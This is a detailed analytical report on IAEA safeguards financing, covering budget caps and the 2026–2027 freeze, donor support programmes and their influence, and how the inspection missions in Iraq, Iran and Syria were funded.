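Director General Mohamed ElBaradei tried twice to win another large budget increase. In 2007 he asked for 22% more for 2008 and 2009, and the Board refused even a 4.6% rise for 2008. In 2009, his last year in office, he asked for 11%. Ten member states sent a letter of protest, although the new Obama administration was willing to accept more than 5%. His successor, Yukiya Amano, asked for 11% again the next year, during a global financial crisis, and then lowered his requests.

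The percentages in the table are changes in the approved regular budget. The last column removes the part that only covered rising prices.

| Budget | Request | Approved increase | Real growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22% for 2008–2009 | 2.8% | None |
| 2010 | 11% | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| 2011 | 11% | 3% | About 2% |
| 2012 | Just over 5% | 2.1% | 1% |
| 2016 | 1.7% | 1.5% | About 1.4% |
| 2026 | 3.8% | None | −3.7% at the forecast rise in costs |

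Larger budget requests did not reliably lead to larger increases. The request for a 22% increase produced no real growth, while the request for 1.7% was granted almost in full. Findlay partly blames the secretariat, which sometimes ignored the state of governments' finances and gave little evidence for the increases it wanted.

Domestic politics in a single member state could also outweigh any argument the agency made. In 2013 the United States refused even an increase for inflation, because a 2011 law was forcing automatic cuts to its spending at home. Its position was, unusually, stricter than that of its partners in the Geneva Group. The United States changed its position only in July, and the Board finished its negotiations in early August.

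### The freeze of 2026 and 2027

High inflation brought another exception in 2023, when member states approved a revised budget that, according to the IAEA, partly made up for rising prices. The 2025 budget returned to the usual rule of zero real growth, in line with the Director General's earlier position, according to his foreword to *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025*.

Member states then chose the freeze, and the IAEA (2025) lists the appropriations for 2026 among the resolutions of the September 2025 General Conference.

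The Statute still provides for annual budgets, so member states must decide separately on the second year of each budget cycle. They do this through a "budget update", which gives them another chance to argue about funding. A 1999 amendment would change the annual requirement, but by 2015 only 57 of the required 108 members had ratified it.

The draft update for 2027 kept the freeze. Two large blocs criticised the draft in the agency's budget committee in May 2026, but neither tried to block it. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries that speaks together with China, called the lack of a price adjustment a further 3.8% reduction. The EU (2026) said that consecutive frozen budgets were real cuts and "will not be sustainable over time", but supported the draft for the sake of consensus. Seven EU countries, including Germany, France and Italy, belonged to the Geneva Group in 2016,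 so some states that had pressed for restraint now considered the freeze too severe.

The Group of 77 also insisted that the freeze set no precedent against the agency's usual method of adjusting for prices. This reservation matters for 2028 because, if member states return to zero real growth from the frozen sum, the agency will get an increase to cover that year's inflation but nothing for the two previous years. Making up the loss would take an increase about as large as those ElBaradei and Amano requested and did not get.

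### Budget and workload

The regular budget rose 23%, from €359.3 million in 2016 to €442.1 million in 2026. Funding for safeguards grew at roughly the same rate, because their share of the budget has stayed roughly level. Nuclear verification gets 39% in 2026, and Findlay described its share as essentially flat for years before 2016.

An increase of 23% over ten years averages 2.1% a year. The agency's costs probably rose faster than that, since the one special budget increase in this period, in 2023, only partly covered that year's inflation. If so, the agency can buy less now than in 2016.

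These figures from Findlay and the IAEA show that the agency's work grew over the same decades. The rows cover different periods, so they indicate only the general direction of change and cannot be used to calculate an exact cost per plant.

| Measure | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA member states | From 166 to 180 | 2015 to 2025 |
| Additional protocols in force | From none to 127 | 1997 to 2015 |
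| Facilities under safeguards | More than tripled | 25 years, by a US government estimate |
| Highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium under safeguards | Six times as much | The same 25 years |
| Inspectors | Steady at about 250 | Several years up to 2016 |

Some of these measures exaggerate the extra work. Most new members are small developing countries with little or no nuclear industry, so they need few inspections. Six times as much plutonium does not need six times as many inspectors if much of it sits in sealed stores. The number of facilities is a better guide, although a new enrichment plant takes far more work than a new research reactor.

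Additional protocols are agreements that give inspectors more information about a country's nuclear activities and access to more places. They add another kind of work because headquarters staff have to check what each country reports. A single political decision can also create a lasting cost. Under a special agreement, the agency safeguards a number of civilian plants in India, which has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It estimated the cost at €2.7 million in 2014.

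Carlson and Tilemann put the number of inspectors much higher, at about 800 in 2026. They probably count a wider group of safeguards staff, because the €68.6 million that the IAEA's three field divisions have for 2026 would come to only €86,000 each for 800 people, including travel. By comparison, the OPCW budgeted about €111,000 per Inspectorate post in 2024 for staff costs alone.

These staff carry out almost 3,000 verification activities in the field each year, according to Carlson and Tilemann. GAO counted more than 1,300 facilities and other locations for 2022, which works out to an average of a little over two activities a year at each.

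Many governments have promised to triple the world's nuclear power capacity, which would add more facilities. The agency writes that it already safeguards a record amount of material and a record number of facilities, and that member states will have to consider separately how to pay for the increase. A 2010 study for the US Department of Energy projected safeguards costs up to 2030 and concluded that the safeguards department's duties would soon outgrow its resources unless the regular budget rose significantly.

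### What the agency postponed, cut or made more efficient

The best-documented damage from the budget cap was to buildings and equipment. Findlay reports that the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, fell into such poor condition that they did not meet the agency's own safety and security recommendations. The cap delayed repairs and construction for years, but member states eventually paid for the work. The Board set up a fund for major investments in 2009, and a new laboratory for analysing nuclear material opened in September 2013, on time and within budget.

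The agency also repeatedly put off upgrades to its computer systems. It planned to continue replacing its 200 to 250 old surveillance cameras in 2016 and 2017, at a cost of €7 million, but the regular budget had no money for this. The regular budget for 2026 also has no money for the programme that replaces safeguards equipment.

Training suffered as well, according to the Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews the management of UN organisations. In 2012 it found that the IAEA spent about 0.6% of its annual budget on staff training and development, while many other UN organisations typically spent about 1%. The unit blamed zero real growth for weakening the agency's human resources. The link is plausible but hard to prove, because many of the organisations that spent more were under the same cap or a stricter one.

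Some cuts affected daily work without obvious loss. The agency reduced staff travel and hired fewer outside consultants in the years before 2016. Under its plans for 2026 and 2027, it limits the number and length of trips and how many people go on each, and it uses AI to save time on administration. It has also reduced staff benefits, according to the EU (2026). The Director General has capped staff costs at 75% of the operating budget, just above their present share, so the agency has little room to protect jobs by cutting other spending.

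The IAEA identified efficiencies worth €4.4 million for 2026 and 2027 together, less than 9% of the €51.0 million that the freeze removed. Some or all of these savings may not be new, since the Group of 77 refers to savings of about €4.4 million that the agency had already reported. To cover the rest, the agency has to do less, postpone more or find donors.

It is much harder to show that the caps have weakened inspections. ElBaradei warned in 2007 that the safeguards function was being "eroded over time", but he was asking for 22% more money at the time. The US National Nuclear Security Administration wrote that safeguards were under more strain than ever before, which Findlay thought perhaps too dramatic. A 2012 study at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found major effects on capital investment, responses to crises and technical cooperation, but not on routine inspections.

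The EU (2026) reported that the agency's internal auditors found that pressure from the frozen budget may spread its efforts across too many tasks. The auditors have less reason to exaggerate than a Director General seeking money, but their finding is still a warning about what could happen. The agency promises that its savings will not reduce the quality of its work, though the secretariat would find it hard to say otherwise in a budget it wants members to approve.

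In June 2026 Director General Rafael Grossi warned that unpaid dues would soon leave the agency unable to meet its legal obligations. This problem is separate from the limits on budget growth, since the agency would have been short of cash even with a larger budget.

### Was the new way of choosing inspections a response to Iraq or to the budget?

The IAEA once planned inspections mainly by the type of plant and the amount of nuclear material in it. It now plans them country by country, an approach it calls the state-level concept. This lets it make fewer routine visits in countries where it sees little risk. A tight budget could explain the change, since the agency had more plants to cover with about the same number of inspectors.

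After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme while accepting safeguards on the material it declared. Checking declared material plant by plant could not reveal work a government had hidden, so the IAEA needed to look at the country as a whole.

The timing suggests that Iraq prompted the IAEA to strengthen safeguards. The agency began doing so in 1991, and the first additional protocol followed in 1997. Both steps raised its costs, as did its new use of satellite images and open sources, so saving money was probably not the secretariat's main aim initially.

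Money played a larger part in the agency's next step, which was to combine its old and new measures into "integrated safeguards". These allow less intensive inspection in countries that have an additional protocol and have passed a broad review of their nuclear activities. The secretariat predicted significant savings, but the agency's external auditor found that it could not show them "in hard figures", and in 2011 urged it to set up a system that would make the results clearer. Another study for the US Department of Energy, in 2010, forecast that the new costs would exceed the savings from fewer inspections, because the agency would need more experts on individual countries, more analysts of open sources and more training.

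Lessons from Iraq therefore explain the change better than the budget does. The budget cap affected how the agency carried out the change and probably made it more attractive to governments. The number of inspectors held steady while the number of analysts rose. Findlay attributes the steady number of inspectors partly to tight budgets, which made remote monitoring more appealing.

### The donors' case and the replies

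Large contributors argue that a fixed budget makes an organisation choose its priorities and look for savings. The Joint Inspection Unit partly agreed in 2012, crediting zero real growth with encouraging efficiency and reform at the IAEA, including better planning, risk management and accounting. Canada used the cap to persuade the agency to judge its programmes by their results. Amano asked every department to cut its budget by 5% and then compete for the money this freed, a method he took from the Japanese government.

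There is evidence that budget discipline worked. Policy and general management's share of the budget fell steadily in the decade before 2016, largely because of greater efficiency. In 2004 a panel advising the UN Secretary-General called the agency "an extraordinary bargain", and in 2006 the White House budget office gave it full marks for value for money. Donors can reasonably ask why an agency with such reviews needs a different budget rule, but its laboratories were decaying in the same years, so high marks for value may be a poor guide to whether an organisation is wearing out its equipment.

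Donors also want to treat all UN organisations alike. A single rule spares governments from judging dozens of requests, each from an organisation that considers its own work essential. Some UN bodies had zero nominal growth budgets long before the IAEA did. However, the United States has not always treated UN organisations alike. A 1999 agreement in Congress called for zero nominal growth at the UN as a whole but exempted the IAEA.

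Carlson and Tilemann reply that governments should treat organisations differently as their tasks change. They call the caps "blunt instruments" and want member states to assess the IAEA's needs on their merits. They also doubt that every government was trying to save money, because some held down the regular budget and then paid voluntarily for the programmes they cared about.

Findlay accepts that the cap has probably made the agency leaner, but he objects that a general limit can lead an organisation to cut everything a little without changing its priorities, and that the harm appears only after many years. The 2016–2017 budget supports his point about priorities. Safeguards were the only major programme it did not name as a priority, although Amano referred to the growing need for verification in the introduction.

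The case for limiting budget growth is strongest for administration, where managers can choose to do less or work differently, and weaker for safeguards. As the EU pointed out in May 2026, the agency has legal obligations under its safeguards agreements, and the material and facilities they cover keep increasing. Greater efficiency can offset some of this growth, but the savings the agency found for 2026 and 2027 are far smaller than the rise in prices alone.

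The long-standing American reading of "real growth" would let spending on legally required safeguards rise with the workload while the cap still applied to everything else. The Group of 77, which wants the budget to reflect the equal importance of safeguards, nuclear safety and the peaceful uses of nuclear technology, would probably resist this. Findlay proposes a wider bargain in which the regular budget would fund technical cooperation, nuclear security and other core work that now depends on donors. Developing countries would get more reliable funding for technical cooperation, and the large payers would have to accept a much higher assessed budget.

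## Voluntary contributions and national support programmes

In 2022 the IAEA allocated $160.6 million of its regular budget to safeguards and received another $27.4 million in voluntary cash contributions for them. Agency officials told GAO that the regular budget often does not cover everything the safeguards department plans to do, and that they expect to keep relying on donors. Governments also contributed equipment, research and staff, but the total value of these contributions is unknown because the agency does not track it.

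Most of this help comes through Member State Support Programmes, through which countries give IAEA safeguards money, experts, equipment or research. The United States started the first one in 1977, when the agency needed new instruments but its members thought it should carry out inspections and leave research to them. According to the IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2020–2021* (2020), the agency still has no dedicated research budget and no specialised facilities for training inspectors or testing equipment. It has to borrow laboratories and nuclear plants from the states it inspects.

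### What governments give

Donors usually give cash for a specific purpose. The UK government's description of its support programme for 2021 to 2024 lists money for updating the safeguards department's computer systems and for COMPASS, an IAEA scheme that helps countries build up their own safeguards authorities. The agency cannot count on being able to move such money to that year's most urgent needs. An American fund, the High Priority Safeguards Project, gives the agency slightly more flexibility because it is meant for urgent, often unforeseen needs.

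Governments also provide staff. A cost-free expert is a specialist whose salary a government pays in full or in part, usually because the agency lacks the skill or cannot afford the post. These experts stay for one to seven years. Junior professional officers are at the start of their careers and usually stay for two years, and their government pays the whole cost. In 2022 voluntary cash paid for 35 cost-free experts and 24 junior officers in safeguards. The IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes*, a page aimed partly at governments that might start a programme, lists the experience these people gain in Vienna among the benefits to donors.

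Other help never passes through the agency's accounts. Two Australian laboratories analyse environmental samples, which can contain traces of undeclared nuclear work. Germany trains inspectors to work at enrichment plants. In the year to June 2025 the agency ran 78 training courses for safeguards staff and held 34 of them outside Vienna, mostly at member states' nuclear plants, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

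The American programme is the largest. The table uses GAO's figures for 2022, which come from State Department sources, including the department's letter pledging the money.

| US programme | Cash | In kind | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance to safeguards | $13.5 million | $4.6 million | Staff, tools and equipment that the IAEA has requested |
| High Priority Safeguards Project | $1.35 million | $4.0 million | Urgent needs |
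| Environmental sample analysis | None | $4.5 million | Work in American laboratories |
| Ukraine Assistance Fund | $2.0 million | None | Safeguards in Ukraine |
| Excess fissile material | $0.75 million | None | IAEA expenses for safeguards at US Department of Energy sites |
| Total | $17.6 million | $13.1 million | $30.7 million in all |

The United States supplied about 64% of the voluntary cash for IAEA safeguards, if the agency received everything the State Department pledged. Governments gave the IAEA $118.5 million in voluntary cash for all its programmes in 2022, of which the United States gave $89.8 million, or 76%. Less than a quarter of the $118.5 million went to safeguards.

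The United States also spends money at home on work that may help the agency later. In fiscal year 2022, the US National Nuclear Security Administration allotted $103.4 million to this work, more than three times the value of direct American help. About $35.8 million was for research and development. Another $14.1 million paid for outreach to other countries, including training for their officials, and $3.2 million paid to teach American reactor developers to design plants that inspectors can easily monitor, for example by leaving enough space for cameras. The total allotment fell to $89.8 million in 2023.

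The IAEA's regular budget for safeguards, cash from all donors, American in-kind support and indirect American work came to about $304.5 million in 2022. The regular budget supplied only 53% of that, and its share would be lower if the total included other countries' in-kind contributions. The comparison is rough, since some of the American research will never lead to anything the agency can use. It still suggests that a government planning a new inspectorate would underestimate the cost if it looked only at the IAEA's regular budget.

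### From a request to a delivery

Enrichment plants store and move uranium as uranium hexafluoride in steel cylinders. The largest are about four metres long and weigh more than 14 tonnes. Inspectors need to know how much uranium is inside and how enriched it is. In 2007 the IAEA published the idea of an automatic station that would measure each cylinder without an inspector present.

Two American government laboratories, Pacific Northwest and Los Alamos, took up the idea using discretionary research funds. Pacific Northwest worked on detecting gamma rays from the uranium, and Los Alamos on detecting neutrons (Brim, 2021, *Longstanding Nuclear Safeguards Project Wraps up with a System Sendoff*). In 2010 both laboratories asked the National Nuclear Security Administration to support further tests, which showed that the methods could accurately measure the contents of a whole cylinder.

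The IAEA made a formal request only after seeing the laboratories' results, asking the US support programme in 2013 to develop a prototype. The agency calls such a request a task. In the US programme, a committee decides which tasks to accept and approves the money. The Department of Energy chairs the committee, which also includes the State Department, the Department of Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An office at Brookhaven National Laboratory administers the programme.

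Once the committee had accepted the task, the programme merged the laboratories' work into one project, with Pacific Northwest in charge. A third laboratory, Oak Ridge, built the system that identifies and weighs the cylinders. The team tested the station at nuclear fuel plants in South Carolina and Washington State and changed the design after each trial. It had to cancel the last big trial in 2020. The IAEA's requirements had changed by then, so the team reworked the frame before sending the station to Vienna for more testing.

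According to GAO, Pacific Northwest delivered the prototype in February 2022, nearly 15 years after the agency published the idea and about nine years after the formal request. The IAEA also lists the transfer of a cylinder verification system under the American programme between July 2024 and June 2025. This may have been a later version or the formal handover after the tests in Vienna.

The agency got a machine that it could hardly have developed on its own, but it had little control over the pace of the work. It could not move the project ahead of the laboratories' other work, and the American committee could have declined the task. On its page for prospective donors, the IAEA promises "No annual commitments", which probably makes it easier for governments to join but is an odd basis for a 15-year project.

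Most tasks are smaller. GAO counted 410 in 2022 across 22 support programmes, including 105 for the United States, 35 for the European Commission, 29 for France and three for China. In the year to June 2025 the IAEA counted 281, although it had two more programmes by then. The drop of about a third may partly reflect different counting methods, because GAO added up the tasks in each programme and so probably counted shared tasks several times, whereas the IAEA counted "distinct" tasks. In one shared task, 14 programmes provided experts to help the agency improve how it plans inspections for each country.

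### Why donors cannot pay for inspectors

The IAEA pays inspectors' salaries and the cost of routine inspections only from the regular budget. Officials told GAO that voluntary contributions are not guaranteed, so the agency cannot rely on them for its core work. If these contributions paid for inspectors and a donor stopped giving, the agency would have to let inspectors go but would still be legally required to carry out the same inspections.

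There is also a good argument from independence, which the officials did not make. A government would have reason to object if a rival paid the salary of the person inspecting its enrichment plant. A donor could meet the agency's concern about reliability by depositing several years of salary in advance, but the government's objection would remain.

Under the rule, the regular budget limits how many inspectors the IAEA can employ, however much donors give. The agency could not spend any of the $27.4 million in voluntary cash for 2022 on inspectors. At €111,000 each, the OPCW's budgeted staff cost per Inspectorate post in 2024, that sum would have paid for more than 200 people, compared with the roughly 250 inspectors the IAEA had in 2016, though salaries at the two organisations may differ.

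Donors can help existing inspectors get more done. Inspectors spend a lot of time reviewing surveillance camera images, and by June 2025 the agency had approved software that does part of this work at seven facilities in Canada. The European Commission is supporting an addition to the system. The Swedish and Finnish programmes helped to test a floating robot that checks spent fuel in storage ponds, which reduces the time people have to spend near the fuel. The Australian programme supplied software that lets the robot work with less supervision. The agency still needs inspectors to visit sites it suspects of hiding something and to question the staff there.

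New equipment also has to be replaced eventually, and donors who pay for it do not promise to pay for its replacement. At the end of June 2025 the safeguards department had about 55,600 items of equipment and software in use, which had cost it more than €259 million. Including buildings and other infrastructure, it valued its assets at €313 million. It expects that from the late 2020s the cost of replacing them will exceed the contributions it has received for this purpose in the past.

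The salary rule does not fully separate inspectors from donor-funded staff. In 2022 the cost-free experts and junior officers worked on subjects including data evaluation and the analysis of countries' nuclear fuel cycles. Such work can influence the agency's conclusions about a country as much as an inspection does.

These staff also depend on the unreliable income that the rule is meant to protect inspections from. The IAEA reports in its 2024 accounts that revenue from voluntary monetary contributions to the whole agency fell by €31.9 million, or 11.4%, which implies a total of about €248 million. Staff costs rose in the same year, partly because donors were funding more posts. One bad year would not necessarily lead to job losses, since donors often commit money for longer, but several in a row could.

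### The rebuilding of the Seibersdorf laboratories

Funding buildings suits donors much better than funding salaries, because a government can pay once and see the result, and no one's job depends on it paying again the next year. The IAEA therefore raised most of the money to rebuild its safeguards laboratories at Seibersdorf from donors.

The IAEA began building its new Nuclear Material Laboratory, which opened in 2013, before it had all the money. At the ground-breaking ceremony, the target for the whole project was €65.9 million, and the agency still had to raise about a third of this, or around €22 million. A shortfall could have left it with a half-finished laboratory, but it is probably easier to raise money for a project that is visibly under way than for a plan on paper.

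The IAEA reports that it finished the work by 31 December 2015 at a cost of €77.16 million, of which 18 member states provided €56.08 million (73%), an average of about €3.1 million each. The remaining €21.08 million presumably came mostly from the agency's own budget. Austria also contributed in kind by making land available, and the IAEA thanked the state of Lower Austria for building a road to the main entrance.

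The final cost of the Seibersdorf laboratory project was 17% above the target at the ground-breaking, yet the IAEA reports that the project finished on budget. The earlier target covered only the laboratories' minimum needs and site security, so the agency probably expanded the project as more money came in. Estimates of laboratory costs based on Seibersdorf should start from the higher figure.

This money paid for a new laboratory for nuclear material, a larger one for environmental samples, a new mass spectrometer, and better power supply and security for the site. Analysis time fell from 55 to 35 days for a plutonium sample and from 20 to 15 days for uranium, which gives the inspectorate more time to act if material is missing. Capacity for analysing nuclear material was expected to grow by more than half.

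The regular budget probably could not have paid for the work at Seibersdorf under its usual limits. In 2026 it provides €6.0 million for capital spending across the whole agency. At that rate, matching what the donors gave for Seibersdorf would take more than nine years, even if the agency spent nothing on other buildings or equipment.

Donors paid for the new laboratories but did not take on the running costs. In 2022 the electricity bill for the safeguards laboratories more than doubled from the year before, partly because Russia was supplying less energy to Europe. The instruments are also ageing. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) sets out what the safeguards department wants from donors, about ten years after they paid for the new laboratories. One of the top priorities is timely replacement of critical instruments in the laboratory network, which includes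 Seibersdorf.

The agency has since used the same approach for a separate project at Seibersdorf. According to the IAEA's *Seibersdorf Facilities and Laboratories*, it is modernising eight laboratories that work on subjects such as food, health and the environment, at a cost of around €94 million. None of them is part of safeguards. The agency announced in November 2023 that it had completed all major fundraising for the project.

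### Donors and the agency's priorities

Findlay accepts that voluntary money and seconded experts help to fill gaps, but he argues that they "distort planning and prioritization". The agency's way of asking for help gives his argument some support. GAO reports that the agency directs requests to particular governments based on its understanding of their interests, priorities and resources. This is a sensible way to get governments to agree, but it also means that an important task may wait for years if no government is interested in it.

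The cylinder station shows that the agency and its donors can influence each other. The agency had the original idea, but American laboratories had already developed the methods by the time it made a formal request. The United States spent about $36 million in 2022 on safeguards research of its own choosing, and a government that spends on that scale will have many finished ideas to offer. An agency without a research budget can reject those ideas but cannot easily pay for an alternative.

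The agency protects against this mainly by publishing a list of what it needs. For the 2026 list, it consulted staff in all its safeguards divisions, and section heads and directors then ranked the proposals. They considered how much each would make safeguards more effective or efficient, whether the benefit justified the effort, how serious the problem was and how soon the agency needed a solution. The published procedure gives donors no part in the ranking.

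Donors can still choose which items on the list to fund. It contains about 80 capabilities, 17 of them top priorities, and the agency labels them by subject so that governments can find the ones they want to support. A government can therefore fund a low-priority item and truthfully say that the agency asked for it. The list would be a stronger protection if the agency also published how much money each item had received, since anyone could then see which priorities donors were neglecting.

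Some of the top priorities are basic, such as being able to keep drawing conclusions about countries after a massive cyber-attack or other disaster. An inspectorate that cannot recover its data will have little use for a new robot, though donors may prefer to pay for the robot because it is more visible.

Finding more donors would reduce the agency's dependence on any one of them. Switzerland started a support programme in 2021, and the United Arab Emirates and Norway followed in 2023. These were the first new programmes since 2013 and brought the total to 23 countries and the European Commission, which was unchanged in January 2026. The agency has also signed agreements with research institutes and other non-governmental organisations. These additions have probably done little so far to reduce its dependence on the United States, which accounted for a large share of the cash and tasks in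 2022.

The agency now wants some governments to become long-term donors for particular areas, such as training or laboratories, which would make planning easier. It is also exploring a fund that could take contributions from private companies for innovation projects. Company money needs more care, because a firm that builds or runs reactors has an interest in how inspectors monitor them.

Influence over findings would be much more serious than influence over equipment, but the agency is better protected against it. The regular budget pays the inspectors. Committees from across the safeguards department review the agency's evaluations of countries, and separate teams re-examine a selection of them each year. Donor countries' laboratories analyse many of the samples, and one of the American laboratories belongs to the US Air Force. But the network has 26 laboratories, in countries including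 China and Russia, and the agency regularly compares their work, so a laboratory that slanted its results would run a considerable risk of standing out.

Donors' experts can have a subtler effect on the methods behind the findings. In the task that 14 programmes shared, they helped the agency describe a model secret nuclear plant and estimate how quickly such a plant could process enough material for a bomb. The agency uses these estimates to judge how fast a country could get a weapon, and it inspects more where a country could get one sooner. A wrong assumption could therefore shift inspections from one country to another. American and Russian experts both took part, which makes a deliberate slant towards either side unlikely, but most of the countries whose inspections depend on these estimates had no expert in the task.

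These examples are fair evidence that donors influence which tools the agency gets and when, but none shows a donor changing a conclusion about a country. Financial records are a poor source of evidence for such interference, because a government that pressured the agency would be very unlikely to record it in a budget.

The salary rule protects the agency's independence better than a published list of priorities, because it keeps donors' money away from inspections altogether. The same reasoning applies to laboratory instruments and data recovery, without which inspectors' work would be of little use. Member states would do better to pay for these through the regular budget and leave donors to finance experiments, where a donor's delay or change of mind does less harm.

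## Paying for missions that no budget foresaw

Wars, revolutions and diplomatic deals have repeatedly given inspectors large new tasks at short notice, outside the normal budget cycle. Iraq's own oil revenue eventually paid for the inspections there in the 1990s. Donors funded the work in Iran at first, and the regular budget later covered part of it. Donors have also paid for most of the work in Syria.

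### Iraq: from borrowed staff to a share of the oil

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The IAEA took on the nuclear work, and the Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) for the rest. In June 1991 the Council voted unanimously to make Iraq pay for its own disarmament, as MEES's *UN Compels Iraq to Pay for its Disarmament* (1991) reports. The Council also encouraged other states to contribute cash, equipment and expertise.

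Iraq did not pay. In August 1991 the Council offered to let it sell $1.6 billion of oil over 180 days, despite the trade embargo, with part of the proceeds going towards the UN's costs. Iraq refused, and according to the Acronym Institute the Council spent the next three and a half years pressing it to accept another scheme. Meanwhile, UNSCOM relied on donations and on staff lent by governments. By the end of 1993 it had spent nearly $80 million, or about $30 million a year, according to Deseret News' *U.N. panel with important task of watching Iraq is nearly broke* (1993).

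The UN Security Council also tried to use Iraqi money that governments had frozen abroad. Its *Resolution 778* (1992) directed such funds to an escrow account, which the Secretary-General managed and could use only for listed purposes, including the full cost of disarming Iraq. The United States described the money as "borrowed", while China objected to seizing assets overseas, according to an article in the legal database vLex.

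Of the 66 governments that had answered the Secretary-General's enquiries by 1994, 61 said they held no Iraqi oil or frozen assets covered by the resolution (United Nations, 1994). Donations to the escrow account remained important, partly because they triggered matching funds from the United States. This money also allowed another user of the account, the commission that compensated victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, to keep operating (United Nations, 1996).

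The oil-for-food programme provided the first steady income. In April 1995 the Council allowed Iraq to sell $2 billion of oil every 180 days, mainly to buy food and medicine. Iraq accepted in 1996, and the first proceeds reached the UN in January 1997, more than five years after the Council had first offered Iraq such an arrangement.

The UN Office of the Iraq Programme later reported that 72% of the revenue went to humanitarian imports, 25% to war compensation, 2.2% to the UN's running costs and 0.8% to weapons inspections. The British government's Iraq Inquiry gives the same percentages. The 0.8% paid for the IAEA's work in Iraq and for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which replaced UNSCOM in December 1999.

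Resolution 986, which set up the oil-for-food programme, allowed the UN to pay the inspectors' operating costs from the programme's revenue but did not set a percentage, so UN administrators probably chose the 0.8% share. The UN Information Service (2005) traces UNMOVIC's own escrow account to resolution 1284, which created the commission, and to two resolutions from 1991. The Security Council adopted resolution 1284 under Chapter VII of the Charter, which allows it to bind a country without that country's consent.

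The table shows the maximum income from a 0.8% share under the limits on oil sales, which the UN Office of the Iraq Programme also lists. Actual income depended on how much oil Iraq sold.

| Limit on oil sales | 0.8% share per six months | 0.8% share per year |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion every six months, at first | $16.0 million | $32.0 million |
| $5.26 billion every six months, from 1998 | $42.1 million | $84.2 million |
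| No limit, from December 1999 | $8 million for each $1 billion sold | $8 million for each $1 billion sold |

The first limit allowed for about as much as UNSCOM had been spending each year, and the second for almost three times as much. The inspectors soon had more money than they could use, because Iraq kept selling oil after UNSCOM left in December 1998, while UNMOVIC could not start inspections there until November 2002. In June 2005 the Council agreed to return leftover money from UNMOVIC's account to Iraq, partly as a credit towards the dues Iraq owed the UN.

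A secure income also made it easier for the UN to employ its own inspectors. UNSCOM's reliance on staff lent by governments had exposed it to accusations that it was helping American intelligence. UNMOVIC describes its staff as UN employees. According to the Iraq Inquiry, governments could still pass intelligence to UNMOVIC but could not expect any in return.

The UN could fund the mission from a share of Iraq's oil revenue only because sanctions had stopped the exports and the Security Council controlled any exception to them. A similar scheme would need a resolution that none of the Council's five permanent members vetoed, and a country under sanctions with something valuable to sell. Even then, Iraq delayed the money for years by refusing to sell.

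The scheme also gave the inspectors an awkward financial interest, because their income depended on sanctions that the Council would lift only once it was satisfied that Iraq had disarmed. Iraq had little control over the money it was paying. In a complaint circulated by the United Nations (1999), Iraq said it had received no financial statements for the escrow account, although resolution 986 required the Secretary-General to keep Iraq fully informed.

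### Iran: from donations to the regular budget

In November 2013 Iran accepted temporary limits on its nuclear programme and more inspections while it negotiated a longer-term agreement. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, estimated that the agency's work in Iran had cost $1 million a month since then (Defense One, *The Tiny, Cash-Strapped Agency at the Heart of the Iran Deal*, 2015). The agency reportedly had to bring inspectors back from retirement (Bipartisan Policy Center, *Funding Inspections Under the Iran Deal*).

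Iran and six world powers reached the full deal in July 2015. It limited Iran's enrichment and its stock of enriched uranium in exchange for sanctions relief. The IAEA still had to pay for the interim inspections until the deal took effect, and in August it needed at least another €160,000 a month for them, according to The Washington Times (2015).

The agency estimated that verifying the full deal would cost about $10 million a year for 15 years on top of its existing safeguards budget, according to GAO's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2016). The Carnegie Endowment (2016) puts the figure at €9.2 million a year and describes Iran as the most expensive country to inspect after Japan. Donors covered the whole amount for 2016.

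From 2017, the IAEA planned to pay about $5.7 million a year from its regular budget and seek the other $4.4 million from donors. The regular budget was to cover inspectors and work under Iran's additional protocol, in line with the agency's rule that donors do not pay for inspectors. The agency seems to have relaxed that rule in 2016, when donations covered these costs too.

The agency's spending in 2016 makes it very unlikely that the deal would cost $36 million a year, the much higher figure that the Bipartisan Policy Center suggested was possible if spending grew as it had under the interim agreement. According to Ilgar, the agency spent €29.8 million from voluntary contributions on safeguards worldwide that year, which was less than $36 million at the exchange rate of the time. That total covered all the extra work in Iran as well as unrelated projects.

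Moving part of the cost into the regular budget made the funding more dependable, but also subject to the limits on budget growth. Carnegie puts the planned transfer at €5.2 million a year, about 4% of the regular safeguards budget for 2016. Unless member states raised the budget by that much, the agency would have to do less elsewhere. In World Nuclear News' *Amano calls for funding for IAEA safeguards activities*, Amano warned that a 1.3% cut in the regular budget was hitting safeguards particularly hard.

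Donations also could not provide experienced inspectors at short notice. The IAEA planned to move 18 of them, about 7% of the roughly 250 it had at the time, from other safeguards divisions to its Iran office. It would hire and train more people, and use remote monitoring and donor-funded experts to cover possible gaps in other countries. The Iran deal therefore left fewer experienced inspectors for safeguards elsewhere, even in 2016, when donors paid the whole bill.

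In November 2023, eight years after the Iran nuclear deal, the International Atomic Energy Agency was still asking for donations one year at a time. It needed €2.2 million to continue its monitoring in Iran through 2024. Laura Holgate, the US ambassador, offered €1 million and asked other governments for the remaining €1.2 million (Holgate 2023, *U.S. Statement*). The €2.2 million was about half of what the agency had planned to raise from donors each year from 2017, probably because Iran had since withdrawn much of the access the deal provided. More money could not reverse Iran's decision two months earlier to bar some experienced inspectors.

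### Syria: two trust funds and a new government

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, during its civil war. The OPCW had to arrange the removal and destruction of Syria's declared weapons at a few months' notice. It opened a trust fund for voluntary contributions to this work and received more than €48 million in 2013 and 2014. All the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014 have since been destroyed.

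In November 2015 the OPCW set up another trust fund, mainly to investigate reported chemical attacks. The fund later paid for work to identify the attackers, check gaps in Syria's declaration and inspect a research centre twice a year. By February 2025 donors had given or pledged €48.1 million, or about €5 million a year, according to the OPCW's monthly report *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025).

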